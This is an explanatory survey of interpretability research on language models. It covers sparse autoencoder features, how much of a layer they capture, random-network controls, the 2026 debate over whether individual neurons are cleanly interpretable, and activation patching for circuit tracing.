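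The SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them, so the model's output provides an independent test of what the feature represents. The tokens whose logits the feature raises most are Arabic characters and parts of characters. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They then prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value. The generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

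Looking at single neurons would not have revealed this Arabic feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic in the 20 texts that activated it most, and only one of those texts contained Arabic. The neuron whose activations were closest to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The group also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, and a new SAE on its activations. The activations of one feature in the new SAE had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

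The group similarly studied features for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). They acknowledged choosing features that were easy to test, since no simple program could recognise text about fantasy games, for example. To assess a fairer sample, they relied on blind ratings, in which features did far better than neurons.

Features can also trigger one another through the text the model generates. For example, one feature activates on words in capitals and another on underscores, and each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other. Together they can produce a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

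### How much of the layer the features cover

To estimate how much of the MLP layer's work the features capture, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with layer ablated − normal loss)

If a model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 when the layer's activations are set to zero, and is 3.21 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, then the loss recovered is 79%. The SAE with 4,096 features recovered this share, and the largest SAE, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

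The researchers warned against reading too much into these percentages. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. Some features are not cleanly interpretable, so recovering the loss does not amount to understanding the layer. The percentages also look better than they should because setting the activations to zero is a harsh comparison. In informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

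A stricter test would replace each activation with one predicted from a written explanation, as OpenAI did for some individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues estimated that the simplest way of doing this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens.

### Feature splitting

The features an SAE finds depend on its size. The Anthropic SAE had one feature for base64 when it had 512 features in total, three when it had 4,096, and many more when it had 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Of the three base64 features, one is active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody on the team had thought to look for this last distinction, and the third feature puzzled them until they decoded the strings that activated it.

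Features also split by the subject of the text. The smallest SAE has a feature for "the" in mathematical text, which raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has a feature for "the" in machine learning text, which does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the largest has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

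Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a large set of very specific features, in clusters with similar directions, and that a small SAE learns one broad feature for each cluster. On this view, a small SAE gives a useful summary, and its exact size isn't very important. They also considered that the L1 penalty might be causing some of the splitting. An SAE incurs a larger penalty for representing "the" and "physics" with two features that are active together than for representing "the in physics" with one, much as in the example with two neurons. They believed at least some of the specific features are real, because the model can predict the next word more sharply with a dedicated feature than by adding the effects of two general ones.

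Cunningham and colleagues also found no natural size or level of sparsity for their autoencoders. As they increased the sparsity penalty, the number of active features fell and the reconstruction error rose smoothly, with no bend to suggest a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

### Features in models with several layers

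Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream, using the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Each SAE needed only 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour to train on one GPU.

They compared the SAE features with four other sets of directions: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose readings are as independent of each other as possible. They calculated OpenAI's explanation score for 150 directions of each kind, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations.

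In the early layers, the SAE features had the highest average scores. In layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Many individual scores were low. The first five features in layer 1 included one for words beginning with "w", which scored 0.55, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11. The researchers suggested that features in later layers might be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not have access to.

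They also tested whether the features could isolate the cause of a behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", Pythia-410M predicts "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the feature activations f′, and used them to edit the residual stream x in the original run:

x′ = x + sum over the chosen features of (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

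They added features to the edit one at a time, starting with those that appeared to matter most, and measured how close the output came to that for the Vanessa sentence. To get equally close, they needed fewer SAE features than PCA directions and smaller changes to the stream. An SAE trained without the penalty had no such advantage. A stronger penalty made the reconstruction less accurate, which limited how close the edited output could get.

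Finally, the researchers traced some features back through the layers of Pythia-70M. One feature in the last layer is active inside brackets and predicts a closing bracket. They ablated the previous layer's features one at a time to see which of them this feature depended on, then did the same for those features. The result was a small circuit of features, an idea that researchers later developed into attribution graphs.

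Cunningham and colleagues reported that their SAEs missed some of the information in the model's activations. When they replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. SAEs for MLP layers also had dead features. In some cases, an SAE with twice as many features as the layer had neurons had so many dead features that fewer live features than neurons remained.

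### Larger models and new kinds of autoencoder

The next step was to try the method on larger models. By the end of their work, Bricken and colleagues thought that much of mechanistic interpretability would depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with a hundred times as many features would have about 20 billion parameters. Since many features are rare, training it might also require a large part of the model's training data. They thought an SAE could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain.

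In 2024 Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. Both were among their companies' leading models at the time and far larger than any model in the 2023 papers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes both efforts as successes in scaling, although most of the paper's results are critical of SAEs.

Researchers also replaced the L1 penalty, which has to do two jobs at once. It determines which features are active, but also reduces the activations of those that are. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe two alternatives that separate these jobs better:

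- A TopK SAE keeps the K highest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2024.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. An activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it stays exactly as it is. The penalty counts the active features and ignores how strong they are.

In the example with two neurons, a JumpReLU SAE's penalty would depend on the number of active features, so reducing the third feature's activation from 2 to 1.9 would not lower it, but using one feature instead of two still would. Two further variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features across a batch of tokens so that some tokens can use more features than others, and Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their features in a hierarchy.

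Training good SAEs for every layer is expensive, so many researchers rely on those that companies publish. Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of them in July of that year for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models in its open Gemma 2 family. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. For every layer, it includes separate SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the largest, on four layers of each model, have about a million. Gemma Scope 2 also includes versions adapted to the chat models, as well as transcoders, which are related networks that imitate an MLP layer's computation.

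*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba, covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It provides TopK SAEs for the residual stream in every layer, with 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. The Qwen team uses the features for practical purposes as well as research. For example, when a model mixed Chinese into an English answer, they ranked the features by activation, found a highly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese.

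### What larger autoencoders leave out

Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better, but still leave a substantial error. The usual measure is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this share for several published SAEs. The examples below are for the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, a similar set for an open model from Meta:

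| Model and layer | Features | Active per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16,000 | 76 | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 64,000 | 61 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | 32,000 | 31 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | 128,000 | 35 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 32,000 | 29 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 128,000 | 32 | 36% |

In each pair, quadrupling the number of features reduces the error by only 14% to 19% in relative terms. If the Llama figures kept improving at the same rate, halving the error would take more than a hundred times as many features. Allowing more features to be active also reduces the error. The larger Gemma SAE leaves 15% unexplained with 61 active features and 12% with 118, but each token takes more work to interpret when more features are active.

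McDougall and colleagues also measured how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, because unexplained variance doesn't show how much the error affects the model's performance. By that measure, SAEs for the residual stream did consistently worse than those for attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly comparable. Part of the error consists of features that a wider SAE would find, and another part may be information that the model does not represent as directions. The team's list of open problems includes measuring how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

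### Controls with random networks

Even if an SAE reconstructs activations accurately and its features are interpretable, those features might reflect the text more than the model. Words and topics are already sparse in ordinary text, and an SAE could pick up this structure from activations that merely pass it along. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of their transformer's weight matrices, which kept the same set of values but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model.

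Many of the scrambled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. The researchers concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce. People also rated the real model's features higher. In the automated test, the scrambled model's features had the higher median score, because single-token features are trivial to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher.

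Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They cite the 2023 paper as showing that automated scores do separate trained from random models, but the medians in that paper's appendix don't match this claim. In some versions of the models, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and in others they replaced all but the token embeddings. They also included the models as they were before any training. For each SAE, they had a language model explain 100 features and then judge from each explanation whether marked tokens in new text were ones that activate the feature.

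In the smaller models, features from the trained versions scored clearly higher. In the largest one, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random network apparently preserves enough information about which token it is processing for an SAE to find features that are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also considered that random networks might make the activations sparser than the input, but they did not settle on a cause.

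Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the two kinds of features, however, when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract properties, while in the random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Because the scores did not reflect this difference, they recommend random controls and more direct measures of abstractness as routine checks.

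Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAEs find the right features. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems realistic, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but BatchTopK found only 3, though it still explained about two-thirds of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that generated the data.

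They then trained SAEs on real activations, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, but restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version the feature directions were random and fixed. In a second the encoder was random and fixed, apart from its thresholds. In a third the directions could move, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. They compared these versions with normal SAEs:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
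|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting chosen concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result for targeted edits is the most troubling, since causal tests are supposed to rule out features unrelated to the model. But the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. The third version's directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with over two thousand dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The comparison shows that common tests barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a restricted one, but it doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues also cite SAEs' poor results on practical tasks as a reason for doubt.

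### What features do, according to the weights

Most of these scores depend on finding a description for the text that activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead propose working out what a feature does from the weights alone, without using any text. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely, and compare its encoder weights with the token embeddings to see which tokens activate it. They also pass its direction through the weights of the next attention layer to see whether the feature changes which tokens a given token attends to, or how much attention that token gets from later ones.

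Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, the top tokens of one feature in Gemma 2 9B include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". By this test, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic. The exact share means little, because the researchers set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more informative and changed little when they moved the cutoffs. In the Gemma models, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features tend to recognise particular input tokens and late features tend to predict particular output tokens.

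The predictions held up when Liu and Deng ablated individual features. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing a comparable non-semantic feature active at the same token changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. They also used the weights to identify features that should strongly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Removing one of these usually changed the attention much more than removing a comparable feature did. Across models and layers, the median ratio of the two changes was between 9 and 37 for features that affect how much attention a token gets, and between 43 and 2,161 for features that affect which tokens a token attends to.

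In most layers of the Gemma models, semantic features had less influence on attention than other features. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, however, features that recognised an input token could have more influence on attention than other features.

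## Neurons or learned features as the unit of explanation

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train and leaves part of the activations unexplained. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they thought a model's own neurons were poor units of explanation. In the two best-known interpretability projects of 2023, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL directly, whereas Anthropic argued that researchers first had to decompose the neurons' activations into features.

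Much of the field followed Anthropic in choosing learned features over neurons, and OpenAI's results gave researchers little reason to prefer neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons.

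### Anthropic's ratings

Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most. To compare neurons with SAE features, they therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text evenly from them. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the samples blind, scoring each interval separately against a hypothesis about the whole unit. The rubric covered how confident and specific the hypothesis was, whether the activations fitted it, and whether it explained the tokens that the unit makes more likely. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered a feature scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

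Jermyn rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. Strong activations fitted his hypotheses better than weak ones.

The group also ran two automated tests. In the first, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict activations on 60 new nine-token snippets, half of them drawn from across the unit's activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the same explanation to judge whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The second test is demanding because Claude had based its explanations on the text that activates a unit and had not seen the unit's effect on the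 output.

The gap between 0 and 12 is too large to put down to one rater's taste. But Jermyn was the only rater and an author of the paper, and the model had one layer with 512 neurons. If neurons take on several meanings because a network has too few of them, the problem should be worst in a layer this small. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

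The individual features that Bricken's team studied also had no close counterpart among the neurons. The Arabic feature's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron with activations most similar to the Hebrew feature's had a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and the closest neuron to the main base64 feature had a correlation of 0.18.

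### Sparse probing and the choice of text

Two other findings helped turn researchers away from neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites both among the objections it tries to answer.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to study how language models represent properties of text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a text is in French. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. If the best single neuron detects French almost as well as the whole layer does, the model may have a neuron dedicated to French. If the probe keeps improving as it gets more neurons, the information is spread across them. The study found clear examples of both, so it does not support a general conclusion about whether neurons are the right unit of explanation. Probing can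 also test only for properties that someone has already named. A neuron that detects French perfectly in the probe's dataset may also activate on something the dataset doesn't contain.

This problem is closely related to the second finding, by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2021, that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. Researchers explain a neuron by looking for text that activates it, so they can find only the meanings that occur in the text they search. Suppose a neuron responds to both chess moves and DNA sequences. Someone who searches sports reports would call it a chess neuron, someone who searches biology papers would call it a DNA neuron, and both would have consistent examples. Sampling from all levels of activation, as Bricken's team did, does not help if the dataset lacks one of the meanings. SAE features are open to the same error, because researchers also train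 and explain them on a particular body of text.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, though they were the main evidence for it in trained networks. The simplest case is a layer whose feature directions don't line up with its neurons. Suppose two neurons store two features, A along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (0.8, −0.6). There are no more features than neurons, and the directions are perpendicular, so both features can be read back exactly. But both neurons change whenever either feature is active.

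A second cause is the training objective, as in Anthropic's example of four equally common features that each determine the next token. With a single on-off neuron, the loss is lower if the neuron activates on two features than if it activates on one. The calculation extends to any number of features. If there are n of them and the neuron activates on k, the model has to guess among k tokens when the neuron is on and among n − k when it is off:

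loss = (k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k)

| Features the neuron activates on | Loss with 4 features | Loss with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| One | 0.82 | 4.55 |
| Half of them | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In a network with only one neuron and 100 features, dedicating the neuron to one feature hardly helps, because it is off 99% of the time. If the neuron instead activates on half of the features, it always halves the number of candidates. The features don't overlap in this example, since the network stores nothing along shared directions.

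Bricken and colleagues note that the argument depends on the loss function. A model that minimised squared error could do just as well, and in some cases better, with single-meaning neurons. SAEs, unlike language models, do minimise squared error, which is one reason to hope that their features will not become polysemantic in the same way.

The example explains why a neuron might cover several features, but not why those features should be unrelated, since all ways of pairing the four features give the same loss. In a real network, a neuron has to detect its features with one weighted sum, which should be easier if the features are related. Whether neurons mostly combine related or unrelated features became the central question in 2026.

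### Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1

Cammarata worked with Olah on InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the first evidence for superposition, and he now thinks they misinterpreted what they found. Information about cars was spread across neurons that mainly detect dogs, and they assumed that later layers would recover it by combining those neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

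According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had looked at the images that activated the neuron most strongly and rejected the idea that it was responding to a likeness between cats and cars.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that the researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak interpretability tools. When he retrained the model on the same data with later improvements to the architecture, without making it larger, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. His best evidence is a direct test of whether superposition was the cause, in which he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If it were, the smallest versions should have been forced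 to combine unrelated things in single neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds.

Other studies of image models favour learned directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original network. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that were missing among the neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, another image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, and found that the neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand. These results suggest that some networks have structure that their neurons don't show. They don't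 contradict Cammarata's claim about improved architectures, since both concern older networks.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Most current language models use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the first:

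activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers near zero. With a gate of 3, the activation is about −5.7 if the up value is −2 and about 5.7 if it is 2. A neuron can therefore have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation. Cammarata calls these the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

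He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with some smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. On this account, one can make sense of most neurons by finding the link between their meanings, which would be impossible if training had combined them at random.

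### Ablating, predicting and simulating neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more careful measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at the startup Goodfire. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

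The group first tested how many neurons matter for a given token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and perplexity would go up by about 6%. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values.

They then asked how many different roles each neuron plays. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

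Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair.
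- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the strongest of these, and the closest to OpenAI's 2023 ablation score, because it depends on how the neuron affects the model's predictions. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because even a vague description is enough to distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. Huang's group had shown in 2023 that explanations with good scores often fail on near misses. All three tests also favour strong activations. This is reasonable if weak activations hardly affect the output, as the ablation suggests, but the descriptions then cover a narrower range of activations than Anthropic's rater was asked to judge.

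In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux's group recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For a neuron's description, passages that resemble the description without fitting it would be a better alternative than random text.

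### Looking at what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, start from a neuron's output, whereas most work on neurons starts from the text that activates them. Many different inputs may activate a neuron, but its output vector is fixed, so it can only push the residual stream in one direction or the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret these vectors.

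One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both when a prompt asks for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when one asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. An automated description of the text that activates it does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If meanings changed from layer to layer, a researcher would have to relearn what every direction means at each one.

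Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

Neurons are convenient to use because they come with the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without training anything. Neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

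Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts that MLP neurons use it too. The residual stream has much more need for compression because every layer shares it. She argues that overlap in both places would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points out that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into working parts yielded fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, neurons could be good units of explanation for MLP layers, though researchers would still need SAEs or something similar for the residual stream.

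### Critics and a study of 23 models

Cammarata's essay attracted wide attention, and several researchers objected within days. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook for interpretability much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

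These objections came before the November papers, which answer part of Potts's objection but not Hilton's. Someone could know the main function of 90% of neurons and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

In a later criticism concerning the data, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to use interpretability to anticipate problems, including in situations unlike anything in training. Bolukbasi's finding is most worrying for that purpose, since a description that fits ordinary text may leave out what the neuron does on unusual text.

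The most detailed reply so far tests whether the sparsity result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the 2.9% in Goodfire's paper. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

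| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share suggests that larger models use their neurons more selectively, but someone who wants to explain a particular prediction has to deal with the number of neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, 286,000 neurons per token comes to about 4,600 per layer. The published SAEs in the previous section's table use between 29 and 76 features per token at one layer. The comparison is not like for like, because the SAEs reconstruct the activations imperfectly, but the difference is large enough that a compact set of learned features remains attractive even if most neurons have a clear meaning. However, inneratom-ai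 credit Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful, so explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

The group also qualified Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

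Experts may look clean partly because the router chooses which tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers limited the analysis to tokens the router had sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers have not tried this on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

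### What counts as one concept

Despite its title, the 23-model study does not test whether neurons have one meaning. The rise in loss after an ablation is a measurement that anyone should be able to reproduce with the same procedure, model and text. The number of neurons a model needs per token is also a measurement, as is the accuracy of a prediction, though accuracy depends on which passages the test includes. Cammarata's 90%, by contrast, depends on someone's judgment about which activations to count and which of them belong together.

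His Titanic neuron shows how much these decisions matter. It activates strongly on text about the ship and more weakly on text about other things, including other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A rater who looks only at the strong activations finds one meaning, while one who includes the weak ones might count three, or might decide that they all belong to the age of steamships and count one again. Cammarata's software had also listed some "unrelated jobs" for the neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", a connection the software missed because it used only the preceding text.

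Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such thresholds, and estimates that closer to 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures in the small samples he examined more closely for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues try to reduce this dependence by defining a neuron's modes through its connections to other neurons. This gives a more objective basis for grouping, but someone still has to choose how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. Shone and Dunlap's 1% likewise depends on which concepts count as unrelated.

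Learned features have the same difficulty. An SAE may have one feature for base64 or three, depending on its size, and a rater could call any of them a single concept. Anthropic's median scores of 0 and 12 are informative because the same person applied the same rubric to both kinds of unit. They cannot be compared with Cammarata's 90%, which comes from a much larger model, better tools and a standard that gives more weight to strong activations. A fair test would have blind raters apply one rule to the neurons and SAE features of the same modern model, on the same text. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% claim but have not yet published results.

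## Tracing circuits that carry out a behaviour

Circuit research starts with one narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, rather than with single neurons or features. In 2023 a circuit's components were mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers, while more recent work often uses learned features.

### Activation patching

The main tool is activation patching, which needs two similar prompts with different answers. For example, GPT-2 small completes the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". A convenient measure of the model's answer is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", called the logit difference.

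The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt for comparison. In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored one. The score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that this closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. Then

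recovery = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

so this component carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If one head passes the information to another, patching either of them may restore the answer.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that only signals that a name comes next has the same activation in both runs and scores 0, however important it is.

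Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which changes break the answer. The two experiments can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting one doesn't change the clean run's answer.

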